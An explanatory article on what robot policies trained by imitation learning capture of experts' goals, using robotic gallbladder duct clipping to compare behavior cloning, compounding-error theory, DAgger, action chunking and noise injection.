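# What Robots Trained on Demonstrations Learn of Experts' Intentions, and What They Miss

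## How a robot learns from recorded demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a robot a task from examples of people doing it. A person performs the task many times, usually by steering the robot by remote control, while a computer records the person's commands and the data from the robot's cameras and joint sensors. Each recording is called a demonstration. A neural network then learns from all the demonstrations to turn what the robot observes into its next action. Roboticists call the learned rule a policy. The idea dates from at least the 1980s, when researchers tried it on a self-driving vehicle. Today, policies trained this way control robot arms that pour water and fold towels and, in a few laboratories, surgical robots.

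A recorded demonstration stores an expert's movements but not the reasons for them. Santana (2025), in the teaching text *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents this as a convenience, because steering a robot yields pairs of situation and action without any access to the expert's internal decision-making. But the lack of access also makes it difficult for the robot to learn the expert's goals.

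### From the console to the log

Gallbladder removal is a good example because one research group has published its recordings in full. Before removing the gallbladder, the surgeon has to close and cut two small tubes, the cystic duct (which carries bile) and the cystic artery (which carries blood). The surgeon puts three small clips on each tube and then cuts it. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of this stage on 34 pig gallbladders, with more than 18,000 short demonstrations totaling about 20 hours.

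They worked on a da Vinci Research Kit, open-source electronics and software that give researchers full control of retired da Vinci robots. Surgeons control these robots from a console to operate through small incisions. *dVRK-Si* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40 institutions have installed the kit since 2012.

The gallbladders came from a supplier, already removed from the animal but still attached to the liver. Surgeons call work on removed tissue ex vivo, and work in a living animal or person, where the tissue bleeds and moves with each breath, in vivo. Most of the surgical evidence on learned policies is ex vivo, but *The Surgeon's Third Hand* (2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes trials in which an automated robot clipped blood vessels in living animals.

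In one demonstration, the operator places the first clip on the duct. The operator sits at the console, wearing a virtual reality headset that shows the view from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical field. The operator moves two robot arms with two hand controllers. One arm holds forceps that keep the neck of the gallbladder taut, and the other holds the clip applier. The operator brings the applier's open jaws around the lower end of the duct and squeezes. Throughout, the computer saves the state of everything 30 times a second. Standard demonstrations in this collection last four seconds on average, or about 120 rows in the log.

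One of those rows, with its matching camera frames, looks like this:

| Entry | Size | As the jaws close on the duct |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frames | 4 images | Two views from the endoscope and one from each instrument |
| Clip applier, tip | 7 numbers, current and target | Where the tip is and how it points; where the operator is sending it |
| Clip applier, joints | 6 numbers, current and target | The bend and extension of the arm |
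| Clip applier, jaws | 1 angle, current and target | How far open the jaws are; how far open the operator wants them |
| Forceps | 14 numbers, current and target | The same entries for the arm that holds the gallbladder |
| Camera arm and supports | Poses and joint positions | Nearly constant |

Other logs record different things. The *Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2023) includes the effort at the joints and the surgeon's pedal presses, which ImitateCholec leaves out. Anything that influenced the operator but isn't in the log is a hidden variable. A plain video of an operation leaves out more, since it shows the scene but not the commands. This was an obstacle for *SurgVIL* (2026), which aimed to train on open-source surgical videos, because they lack the synchronized robot movements contained in its own 1,700 remote-control demonstrations.

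Even with a complete log, researchers have to decide which numbers to treat as the action. In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that training on the commanded target pose almost never worked, because the joint sensors on these old robots can misplace an instrument by as much as 5 cm. Movements relative to the current position are far more consistent, so the team subtracted the current pose from the target pose and trained on the difference. The robot then tied 18 knots in 20 attempts, compared with none in 20 when trained on absolute positions. The policy received only the four images as input, and the team used the logged positions to calculate what it should predict.

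### The training objective

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to use such a log. Write oₜ for the observation at moment t and aₜ for the action that the operator took at that moment. A policy with adjustable parameters θ gives every possible action a probability, π(a | o; θ). Training searches for the θ that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ)

The sum runs over every logged moment of every demonstration, which for ImitateCholec would mean about 2.3 million terms. A term is close to zero when the policy gave high probability to what the operator did, and strongly negative when the policy gave it low probability. The computer draws a few moments at random, calculates which small change to θ would raise their terms, makes the change and draws again. The draws mix moments from different recordings. Santana points out that treating the pairs as independent ignores the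 connection between one action and the next.

If the policy's probabilities follow a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted action μ, the log-probability of each recorded action aₜ equals a constant minus a positive multiple of (aₜ − μ)². Maximizing the sum of these log-probabilities is then the same as minimizing the sum of squared differences between the predicted and recorded actions.

No term in the sum represents a goal or an outcome, so the sum would be the same even if a clip slipped off the duct a second after the recording stopped. The sum also weights all moments equally, so an error of 0.3 mm adds as much to it while the applier crosses open space as when the jaws are about to close on the duct.

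Behavior cloning by itself uses only the sum, but goals can enter in other ways. Hansen and colleagues applied a standard of success to their data by reviewing each recording to confirm that it showed a complete and correct task. The observation, which is the input to the formula, can also include an instruction in words that names a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a separate family of methods, tries to infer the goal from the demonstrations.

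### The main kinds of policy

An action-chunking transformer, or ACT, predicts a run of future actions, called an action chunk, all at once. It uses the transformer, the network design behind language models, to turn camera images into movements. Training penalizes the absolute difference between the predicted chunk and the demonstrated one, along with a second term that matters only during training. In the knot-tying experiments, each chunk was 100 steps long. Successive chunks overlap, so the robot can average their predictions for the same instant, which smooths the motion.

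A diffusion policy produces its chunk by removing noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to a demonstrated chunk, and the network learns to predict that noise. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a usable movement remains. This helps when experts handle the same situation in different ways. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts one average movement may steer into the obstacle, whereas a diffusion policy can generate a path on one side. Diffusion policies don't always perform better, however. When Kim and colleagues trained both methods on the same demonstrations with the same relative movements, the diffusion policy tied 4 knots in 20 attempts and ACT tied 18. These results come from one laboratory with one set of training choices, so they don't establish a general ranking.

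Vision-language-action models start as large networks trained on images and text, often at internet scale, and are then trained on robot data to output actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes them as part of a broader shift from separate modules for perception, planning and control to single networks that map sensor data directly to actions. Current examples include SmolVLA, a small open model from Hugging Face, and π0.5, from Physical Intelligence. Both produce their chunks by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction that leads from noise back to the demonstrated movement. The earlier training helps most when demonstrations are scarce. In a ball-sorting test reported in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations,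 and ACT in 1 of 40. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40.

The surgical system trained on the ImitateCholec recordings uses ideas from several of these designs. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one policy to choose an instruction in words and another to turn that instruction and the images into movement. The system completed the clipping and cutting on all eight test gallbladders, none of which had appeared in training, while people reloaded the clips and changed the tools.

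In training, diffusion and flow matching replace the log-probability above with a measure of how well the network repairs a corrupted demonstration. The network still learns to reproduce the recorded movement, so the point about goals and outcomes applies to these policies too.

### Open loop and closed loop

A robot runs open loop when it carries out commands without using new observations, and closed loop when each new observation affects its next command. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat the closed loop as the defining feature of physical interaction, because a robot's actions change the world and therefore what it observes next.

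A policy that uses chunks moves the robot open loop within each chunk and takes in new images between chunks. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the SRT-H work, the system predicted about two seconds of movement at a time and carried out roughly 20 steps when clipping or cutting and 30 when grabbing. *Adaptive Action Chunking for Robotic Imitation Learning* describes the compromise in choosing a chunk length: long chunks give smooth movement but tend to fail at the moment of contact, when the robot needs fine adjustment, while short chunks are more accurate but jerky.

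An easy way for researchers to judge a policy without running a robot is to measure its offline error. They set some demonstrations aside before training, give the policy each recorded observation from them, and compare its predicted action with the expert's recorded one. Even after a bad prediction, the next observation is the one that followed the expert's action, so the test doesn't show how the policy would handle the results of its own mistakes.

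Closed-loop performance is how well the learner does when it controls the robot. A slightly wrong movement then produces a slightly unfamiliar view, which may make the next prediction worse. Roboticists call this growth of small mistakes compounding error.

Cowling compared policies' offline error with their success in 930 real attempts to pick a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket, using a cheap robot arm. The policy with the lowest offline error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrators had paused before moving, and the policy had evidently learned the pause. When Cowling cut the idle opening seconds from the training data, success on matched runs rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70. Offline error did not reveal the problem because the arm eventually moved in every recording.

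Some of that contrast comes from the scoring, because Cowling scored the diffusion policy over 24 future steps and ACT over 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. Comparing SmolVLA and π0.5 is fairer, because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. After 200 demonstrations their offline errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. Nearly all of the difference in success came from whether the arm started moving, since the two did about equally well once it had.

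So offline error does help predict success, and how well depends on which errors are counted. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 versions of several policies in simulation, ranking them by ordinary offline error and by success. The correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. It strengthened to −0.87 when the researchers counted only the errors at decisive moments, such as a grasp or an insertion, and allowed for small differences in timing. The logs did not mark these moments, so a separate AI model had to identify them from the videos.

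### Four meanings of "intention"

People who ask whether a robot has learned an expert's intention can mean different things by "intention." The clip on the duct helps distinguish these meanings.

An expert's "intention" sometimes means the immediate target of a movement, or where the operator wants the tool's tip and jaws to be in the next instant. The log records this target thirty times a second as a commanded position, even when the arm has not yet reached it. Behavior cloning trains on these positions or on differences computed from them, so in this narrow sense a cloned policy does learn the operator's intentions.

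An expert's intention can also mean the end state the operator is working toward, which here is a locked clip across the lower end of the duct. No column in the data records this goal. A network could still learn a good deal about it, since many recordings converge on the same spot and each folder's name identifies the task. But Hansen and colleagues used clips with disabled latches so they could repeat the motion many times on one organ, and fitted a working clip only for the final demonstrations of each task. Most of the recordings therefore show the approach and the squeeze, but not a locked clip.

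A surgeon clips the duct and the artery so that bile and blood do not leak after the cut. These demonstrations were recorded on removed organs, where no blood pumps through the artery, and a clamp at the end of the duct kept bile from running out. A badly seated clip could therefore have had much the same visible effects as a good one. The policy had little chance to learn that clips are meant to prevent leaks, even if it learned where to place them.

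Finally, intention can include the judgment that it is right to act. Before clipping, a surgeon has to see both tubes clearly and be satisfied that they are the duct and the artery. The ImitateCholec team exposed the tubes by dissection before it started recording, and it set aside about 10% of the organs because their vessels crossed or branched abnormally. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, then made the recordings. Every row they recorded comes after the decision to clip, and in none of them was leaving the tube alone the right action.

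## Three views of what demonstrations pass on

The log of a clip placement records the operator's targets from moment to moment but not the reason for the clip. Researchers disagree about how much that omission matters. Some expect a large, varied set of demonstrations to pass on the expert's competence anyway. Others think the problem is in the closed loop, where a policy has to act on the results of its own earlier actions, and they want corrections or practice there. A third group thinks the robot needs the goal itself, so someone must state it or give the robot a way to infer it.

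The names coverage view, feedback view and purpose view are used here for convenience, and the three positions don't belong to rival camps. Chelsea Finn, who works at both Stanford and Physical Intelligence, coauthored leading papers behind both the coverage and feedback views.

### The coverage view

In July 2025, Johns Hopkins University announced SRT-H, a gallbladder surgery robot that its researchers had built with colleagues at Stanford. Axel Krieger, the roboticist whose team built it, said that it moves the field from robots that execute specific tasks to robots that "truly understand surgical procedures." *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, in Neuroscience News, reprints the full announcement, and Musto's *A robot might perform your next surgery* repeats the quote in the Independent. Krieger was comparing SRT-H with his group's 2022 robot, which needed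 specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. He said the earlier project was like teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route, while the new one was like teaching it "to navigate any road, in any condition."

"Understand" is a strong word for what behavior cloning produces. Krieger described the method more plainly in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025): "we can tie what the robot sees to what the robot should do." The two descriptions are compatible if understanding a procedure means responding correctly to whatever comes up during it. Most people would say that a trainee who clipped every duct correctly, including the awkward ones and the ones where the first clip missed, understood the job, and they wouldn't look for a separate record of the trainee's goal.

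Krieger's claim is narrower than it sounds, though. He also told Science Friday that a surgeon would always supervise and could take over at any point, so a person would still decide whether to stop. The announcement says the robot learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons, but the operators in Hansen and colleagues' recordings were research assistants.

On this view, a policy must be trained on mistakes and their correction as well as on flawless demonstrations. Krieger said that getting the right training data was the hardest part of the project. His team had to predict the robot's small errors and recreate them on purpose by starting recordings with the clip applier or the scissors slightly off target. A recording that starts from a deliberate mistake and shows how to correct it is called a recovery demonstration.

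Kim and colleagues explain that repair matters so much in surgery because a long procedure fails if any step fails. The clipping and cutting stage has 17 tasks. If each succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole stage would succeed only about 42% of the time. Even at 99% per task, it would succeed about 84% of the time. The team therefore prefers a system that can recover from small mistakes to one that has to avoid them all.

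The wider argument for coverage is about scale. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026; Krieger is among the senior authors) argue that a "fundamental data problem" has slowed progress on autonomous medical robots. For more than a decade, the main public collection of surgical robot recordings held about three hours. *Open-H-Embodiment* pools 780 hours from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. In general robotics, they argue, each larger and more varied collection has produced policies that generalize better, because "data diversity, multimodality richness, and scale compound."

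Nelson and colleagues say general-purpose policies still do badly at surgery because ordinary manipulation is too unlike work on soft tissue through an endoscope, "not because their architectures are inadequate." If they are right, the field needs more surgical recordings and can keep its learning methods. They concede that current surgical models are fragile and fail when a procedure varies, as the coverage view would predict for a field with so few recordings.

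A big collection can still have poor coverage. A thousand clips recorded on one artificial gallbladder could teach the policy very little about how real tissue looks. *SurgVIL*, also from Krieger's group, addresses this by combining demonstrations on artificial organs, which supply accurate movements, with public surgical videos, which supply variety in appearance. The videos don't include the surgeon's commands, so software estimates how the tool moved by adjusting a 3D model of the instrument until its image matches each frame. These estimates are rougher than a robot's own log, so they get half the weight in training.

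Gao and colleagues likewise suggest seeking out new objects and surroundings once repetition brings diminishing returns. When imitation fails, they advise researchers to examine the data coverage, the chunk length, the training choices and the mismatch between training and use, "rather than supervised learning itself." (Supervised learning means learning from examples with the right answers attached, and behavior cloning is one case of it.) Another survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), notes that researchers often discard failed attempts or label them only coarsely, so policies get little exposure to missed grasps and slipping objects.

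The coverage view can become impossible to refute, because after any failure a researcher can find something about the situation that no demonstration contained. The view is testable only when its supporters say beforehand which demonstrations would prevent the failure and roughly how many would be needed.

### The feedback view

Suppose a policy matches the expert almost perfectly on recorded data. People who hold the feedback view still wouldn't trust it, because a low offline error doesn't guarantee good closed-loop performance. Write d_E for the range of situations that the expert's actions lead to, and d_π for the range that the policy's own actions lead to. Let ℓ(o) be the distance between the policy's action and the one the expert would take after observation o. There are then two averages to consider:

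Offline: the average of ℓ(o) when o comes from d_E

Closed loop: the average of ℓ(o) when o comes from d_π

Behavior cloning reduces the offline average. The two averages are equal if the policy copies the expert exactly, but any error can lead the robot into situations that are common in d_π and rare in d_E, where training has had little influence on what the policy does. More demonstrations of the same kind help only indirectly, by making the robot's departures from the expert's path smaller or rarer.

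Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some tasks the gap between the two averages grows exponentially with the length of the task, unless the policy is of a more complex kind or the expert's demonstrations are "sufficiently spread." Spread-out data is close to what supporters of the coverage view recommend.

*π∗0.6* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, includes a section headed "Why is imitation not enough?" There the company traces compounding error to small mistakes such as putting the gripper in the wrong spot or knocking something over. It writes, "The small mistakes can be fixed, but the compounding errors lead to failure." The company thinks language models suffer less from this because they produce a static output.

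Physical Intelligence's remedy, a method called Recap, adds coaching and practice to the demonstrations. In coaching, the robot runs its current policy and a person takes the controls when something goes wrong. The resulting record resembles a recovery demonstration, except that nobody had to guess the mistake in advance, and it covers "the situations that the policy actually puts the robot into." But the company acknowledges that coaching depends on a person stepping in at the right moment and making a good correction. That works for obvious mistakes and less well for the fine details that make a robot fast and consistent.

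Practice is supposed to supply those details. If the robot copied all its past attempts, it would learn to repeat its errors, so the training must distinguish good actions from bad ones. This is difficult when an action's consequences appear only later. A robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle may have no trouble until it tries to insert the holder into the machine.

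Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, the technical paper on the method, handle the delay by training a second network to estimate the value V(o) of a situation, which is higher the closer the robot is to finishing the task. They then calculate the advantage of each action, which measures how much better things went over the next n steps than the network had predicted:

A(oₜ, aₜ) = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

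The r terms are rewards, which depend on whether the attempt succeeded. If the value network has learned that a crooked grip usually leads to failure, V drops soon after the grasp, so the grasp gets a low advantage even though the visible failure came later. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with an extra input that labels each one. When the robot is working, that input is set to "good."

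Amin and colleagues argue that a policy trained by imitation "can only be as performant as the demonstration data." Practice can go beyond the data because it adds a measure of the outcome, which the behavior cloning formula lacked. But somebody has to choose that measure. If people judged a clip from the camera image, the robot would learn to place clips that look closed. They would have to check for leaks for the measure to reflect the surgeon's reason for placing the clip.

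Trial and error is also a poor fit for surgery. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. A robot can try again after dropping a towel, but not after cutting the wrong tube. Surgical robots would probably have to practice on removed organs or in simulation, and both differ from a living patient.

### The purpose view

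Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, ask why people can learn a household chore from one or two examples when robots need hundreds or thousands. They conclude that the main obstacle is "not a lack of demonstrations, but a lack of abstraction." A task can require different motions in different rooms, and one motion can serve several tasks. A robot that learns only the motions therefore cannot reliably tell what should stay the same when the scene changes.

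In the gallbladder recordings, for example, the operators always clipped the left tube first, which was typically the cystic duct. Hansen and colleagues named the tasks after the left and right tubes, and they excluded organs in which the duct and the artery crossed. A policy could therefore reproduce nearly all of these recordings by targeting either the left tube or the duct. The two policies would act differently only in a patient whose tubes are reversed.

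Bayes' rule shows why more recordings of the same kind don't help. Let E be a possible explanation of what the demonstrator was trying to do, D the set of demonstrations, τₖ the motion in demonstration k, and xₖ the scene in which it began. Zandonati and colleagues write:

p(E | D) ∝ p(E) × p(τ₁ | x₁, E) × p(τ₂ | x₂, E) × …

The term p(E) is how plausible explanation E was before anyone saw the demonstrations. Each later term is the probability of the recorded motion if E had been the demonstrator's aim, assuming that people pursue their aims fairly sensibly. When the duct is on the left, "clip the left tube" and "clip the duct" make the recorded motion equally likely. Those terms cancel when the two explanations are compared, so even a thousand such recordings would not change the odds between them.

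A recording with the duct on the right would settle the matter, and supporters of the coverage view would collect one. The other option is to use better background knowledge, which enters through p(E). Zandonati and colleagues get this knowledge from a model trained on images and text, which proposes explanations as short programs. A planner then computes a new motion for each new scene.

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Imitator Game* that "humans imitate at the level of intent." Someone who has seen soup stirred with a spoon can stir it with chopsticks, or in a wok, without another lesson. They argue that robot policies go from images and instructions to actions "without explicitly inferring the demonstrated task," and that this is why robots struggle to learn from the huge amount of human video online, where the tools and surroundings rarely match the robot's own.

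A person could also tell the robot the goal. SRT-H accepts spoken commands, but the ones quoted in the Johns Hopkins announcement, such as "grab the gallbladder head," specify an action but not its purpose. An instruction would have to mention the duct to resolve the ambiguity about the tubes, and the policy would need to recognize a duct by something other than its position.

Knowing the goal doesn't give a robot the skill to reach it. Zandonati and colleagues' system learns no new movements and can only plan how to pick up, move and place objects. A surgical version would need a planner that could predict how soft tissue stretches and tears, which is much harder. A robot with a good planner could also infer the wrong goal and carry out the wrong task competently, whereas a policy that merely copies motions may fail in an unfamiliar scene.

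### Where the views agree

Everyone quoted here would keep using demonstrations. Physical Intelligence expects them to "define new behaviors," and expects coaching and practice to improve those behaviors later. Its model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before it practices anything. The purpose view also depends on demonstrations, because the robot infers the goal from them.

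The Johns Hopkins and Stanford team used both staged mistakes and a form of DAgger to train SRT-H. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right answers for situations that the learner itself has reached. Kim and colleagues designed the system's upper policy to issue corrective instructions, and they hope that human interventions will "serve as learning opportunities." Gao and colleagues defend supervised learning but write that "Coverage alone is insufficient," because demonstrations can contain errors and a mixture of personal styles. They recommend testing policies on full tasks instead of trusting a low offline error.

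The practical disagreement is about what to do when a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations starts to fail. A laboratory with a limited budget could record more varied cases, correct the robot as it works, or build a system that represents the goal.

### Five questions that separate the views

Few of these researchers discuss all five of the questions below, so some of the predictions extend their arguments to matters they haven't addressed.

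| Question | Coverage view | Feedback view | Purpose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do small copying errors have to grow? | Not where demonstrations cover the surrounding situations | Yes, until training includes situations the policy reaches itself | Less so if the robot keeps replanning toward a goal |
| Can a policy cope with what the recording left out? | Often, if varied data expose the misleading cues | Partly, because acting on a misleading cue leads to visible failures | Not fully, because even a complete log leaves the reason open |
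| Does someone have to demonstrate recovery? | Yes, and staged mistakes will do | The robot must learn from its own mistakes, through corrections or practice | No, if the robot has the goal and can plan |
| Does the goal carry over when the motion must change? | As far as the demonstrations vary | Only with corrections or practice in the new conditions | Only if someone states the goal or the robot infers it |
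| How much surgical judgment is in the data? | As much as the recorded decisions contain | Little, beyond what supervisors' corrections and known outcomes add | Little, because actions don't reveal the reasons for them |

The most informative experiment on copying errors would hold the number of demonstrations fixed and vary only the range of situations they cover. If a wider range stops the errors from growing, without any data from the robot's own attempts, that would lend considerable support to the coverage view. If the errors keep growing until the robot gets corrections, the result would favor the feedback view just as strongly.

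The question about omissions involves two problems, missing sensors and causal confusion. All three views can accept that practice can't make up for a missing sensor. They differ over causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but isn't the reason for it. The position of the left tube could be such a cue. More varied recordings would break the link between the cue and the action. Practice would penalize the robot for relying on the cue, provided that in some practice cases the cue points to the wrong action.

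A fair test of recovery would compare corrections collected during a robot's own attempts with the same number of staged mistakes. Corrections add data as well as feedback, so a policy that improves after coaching might have improved just as much with the staged mistakes. Testing the purpose view instead requires checking whether a robot can get out of trouble that nobody demonstrated, including cases where repeating the same action won't work.

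If the gallbladder moves a few centimeters, the robot needs a new path to the same clip site. A policy trained on varied positions might find that path without having learned the purpose of the clip, so success would fit all three views. Testing the purpose view requires a larger change in the motion, such as replacing the clip with a suture, which would keep the purpose but change almost everything else.

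Judgment is the hardest of the five to study with existing data. Under all three views, the gallbladder recordings contain almost no judgment, because every demonstration begins after the decision to clip. The views differ on whether recordings of surgeons hesitating, changing the plan or leaving a tube alone would be enough to teach it. The log may look the same whether a surgeon stops because the anatomy is unclear or because a tool needs cleaning.

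## Whether small copying errors must grow

No policy repeats an operator's commands exactly. Suppose the clip applier drifts 0.1 mm from the operator's path. Nobody will notice the drift if each later command halves it, but if each one increases it by 10%, at 30 commands per second, the applier will be more than a centimeter off in under two seconds. A policy that shrinks the drift and one that increases it could have exactly the same offline error.

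### The classical result

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this growth can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, each of which costs nothing if it goes well and at most 1 if it goes badly. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations in the expert's own demonstrations. They proved that

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

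The bound has one factor of T because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and a second because that mistake may take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where in the worst case every remaining step goes badly. If ε is 0.01 and T is 100, the extra cost is at most 0.01 × 100², or 100. A 100-step task can't cost more than 100 anyway, so the bound gives no guarantee for a policy that matches the expert 99% of the time.

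The bound is pessimistic. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake would spend about 37 of the 100 steps in trouble, on average. But in a 10-step task it would spend only about half a step in trouble, so making the task ten times longer leads to about 70 times as many steps in trouble.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The expert's answers for the situations that the learner reached join the original demonstrations, the learner retrains on everything collected so far and tries the task again, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes

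cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

plus a small constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the main term is 0.01 × 100, or 1.

Comparing 100 with 1 slightly favors DAgger, because ε now refers to the situations the learner itself gets into, where 99% accuracy may be harder to reach. The value of u matters more. If an expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. But no expert can undo cutting the wrong tube, and in that case u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. DAgger also needs an expert who will keep answering questions, since the number of rounds in the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT. In one of the original tests, on the video game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program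 that could answer as many questions as needed.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the dependence on T can disappear without any extra questions to the expert. As Simchowitz and colleagues summarize it, the result applies to policies that minimize the log-loss, which is the behavior cloning sum with its sign reversed and is also used to train language models.

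This result and the classical one both require a policy that can match the expert's choice exactly, which is possible for a chess move or a word but not for a target position of 41.3027 mm. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which a learner with n perfect recordings gets within about 1/n of the right number, yet has zero chance of hitting it exactly. Every action then counts as a mistake, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless however good the policy is. A theory for robot arms has to measure how far off an action is.

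### When actions are continuous

Simchowitz and colleagues supply one, and its main result is worse than T². They deliberately make the setting easy. The expert always responds to the same situation in the same way, and the response changes smoothly as the situation changes. The system is also stable, both by itself and when the expert controls it, so if two copies start slightly apart and receive the same commands, the gap between them shrinks by a steady factor. The learner has n demonstrations, doesn't know how the system responds to commands, and can't practice or ask questions.

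They prove that some tasks of this kind are very hard for a "simple" policy. A simple policy is smooth, acts only on the current situation, and either has no randomness or has the same randomness everywhere. If εₙ is the offline error that a good learner can reach with n demonstrations, then in the worst case

closed-loop error ≥ constant × 1.05ᵀ × εₙ

until the error reaches a ceiling that doesn't depend on T. For a standard four-second recording of a clip placement, with about 120 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 350. More demonstrations would reduce εₙ, but if εₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, making up for a factor of 350 takes 350 times as many demonstrations. The figure of 1.05 comes from systems constructed for the proof, and nobody has measured it on a robot. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, which is much weaker than showing that clipping a duct is one of them.

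A toy case shows how a policy can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still fail. Let x be the instrument's distance in millimeters from the correct path and u the correcting movement. The system follows

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t)

so a deviation shrinks by 10% per step if nobody does anything. The expert is very good and never leaves the path, so every row in the log has x = 0 and u = 0. Here are three rules that a learner could extract from that log:

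| Learner's rule | Error on the log | Change in x per step | 0.1 mm after 50 steps | Error if the expert also shows u = −0.4 at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.2x | 0 | × 1.1 | 11.7 mm | 0.6 mm |
| u = 0 | 0 | × 0.9 | 0.0005 mm | 0.4 mm |
| u = −0.4x | 0 | × 0.5 | Practically 0 | 0 |

A million more recordings at x = 0 would not distinguish the three rules, but one recording of the expert 1 mm off the path, moving 0.4 mm back toward it, would. One recording is enough only because these rules are straight lines through zero. A neural network could match the expert at 1 mm and still move wrongly at 3 mm.

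The toy case leaves out the hard part of the proof, because its learner could stay safe by doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues rule out this option with two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The expert's way of stabilizing either system would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the demonstrated actions. Any simple policy that matches them makes one of the two systems unstable, and the learner can't tell which system it is controlling.

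The theorem doesn't depend on how the learner trains. It covers inverse reinforcement learning without further practice and methods that start with a measure of how bad every outcome is. Knowing how the system responds to commands would help, because the learner could then rule out every policy that destabilizes the system.

Policies that aren't simple can keep small copying errors from growing. A policy with memory can compare its last command with what happened next to identify which system it is controlling. One that alternates between two opposite corrections will eventually use the right one. Randomness that varies with the situation, as in diffusion policies, can also work. In simulations of one of the constructed systems, a diffusion policy did better than plain behavior cloning, and running its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. The plain policy's closed-loop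 error rose during training even as its offline error fell. Random commands did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself if nothing keeps pushing it the wrong way.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for some systems that are unstable without the expert, the worst-case error at least doubles with each step up to a ceiling. This holds for any policy and any training method that uses only the expert's normal demonstrations. But plain behavior cloning works if the expert steadies the system and the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path. The gap between offline and closed-loop error then grows at most linearly with T.

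### Chunks and noise

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) turn these ways to avoid growing errors into two practical remedies. Simchowitz and Pfrommer worked on both papers.

The simpler remedy is to execute actions in chunks. A policy that observes the scene after every step can react badly to its own error each time. During a chunk it can't react, and if the system is stable and the chunk is long enough, the error shrinks before the policy observes the scene again. Zhang and colleagues prove that the closed-loop error is then at most a constant times the offline error, regardless of the task's length.

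The bad rule in the toy case, u = 0.2x, shows what "long enough" means. Suppose the policy plans its chunks with a rough internal model in which each deviation shrinks to 0.7 of its size per step. From a deviation x it will command 0.2x, then 0.14x, then 0.098x, and so on. Adding these commands to the system's real behavior shows that a chunk of k steps multiplies the deviation by 2 × 0.9ᵏ − 0.7ᵏ:

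| Steps executed before looking again | Change in x per chunk | 0.1 mm after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.10 | 11.7 mm |
| 5 | × 1.01 | 0.11 mm |
| 10 | × 0.67 | 0.01 mm |

The internal model is wrong about the system, but chunks of ten steps work anyway. The proof allows for this because it doesn't require the model to be accurate, but does require that the policy would be stable under that model.

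The condition on the real system is much stricter, since it must be stable without corrections from the policy. Robot arms often meet it because most policies output a target position and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm toward it. When Zhang and colleagues simulated an arm hanging up a tool, success rose sharply when the policy executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action helped much less. On a simulated running animal, which is unstable without control, chunking severely hurt performance. Surgery could combine both cases, since the controller steadies the instrument but not a needle slipping out of its jaws.

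The other remedy, noise injection, works without that stability. While the expert demonstrates, the computer adds small random movements to the commands, so the expert must keep steering the instrument back to the intended path. The log stores the command the expert meant to give, without the noise. In the toy case, a random push to x = 1 would produce the missing row. Zhang and colleagues combine these recordings with ordinary ones, because a policy trained only on disturbed demonstrations never quite learns the undisturbed path. They prove that closed-loop error then grows at most in proportion to T.

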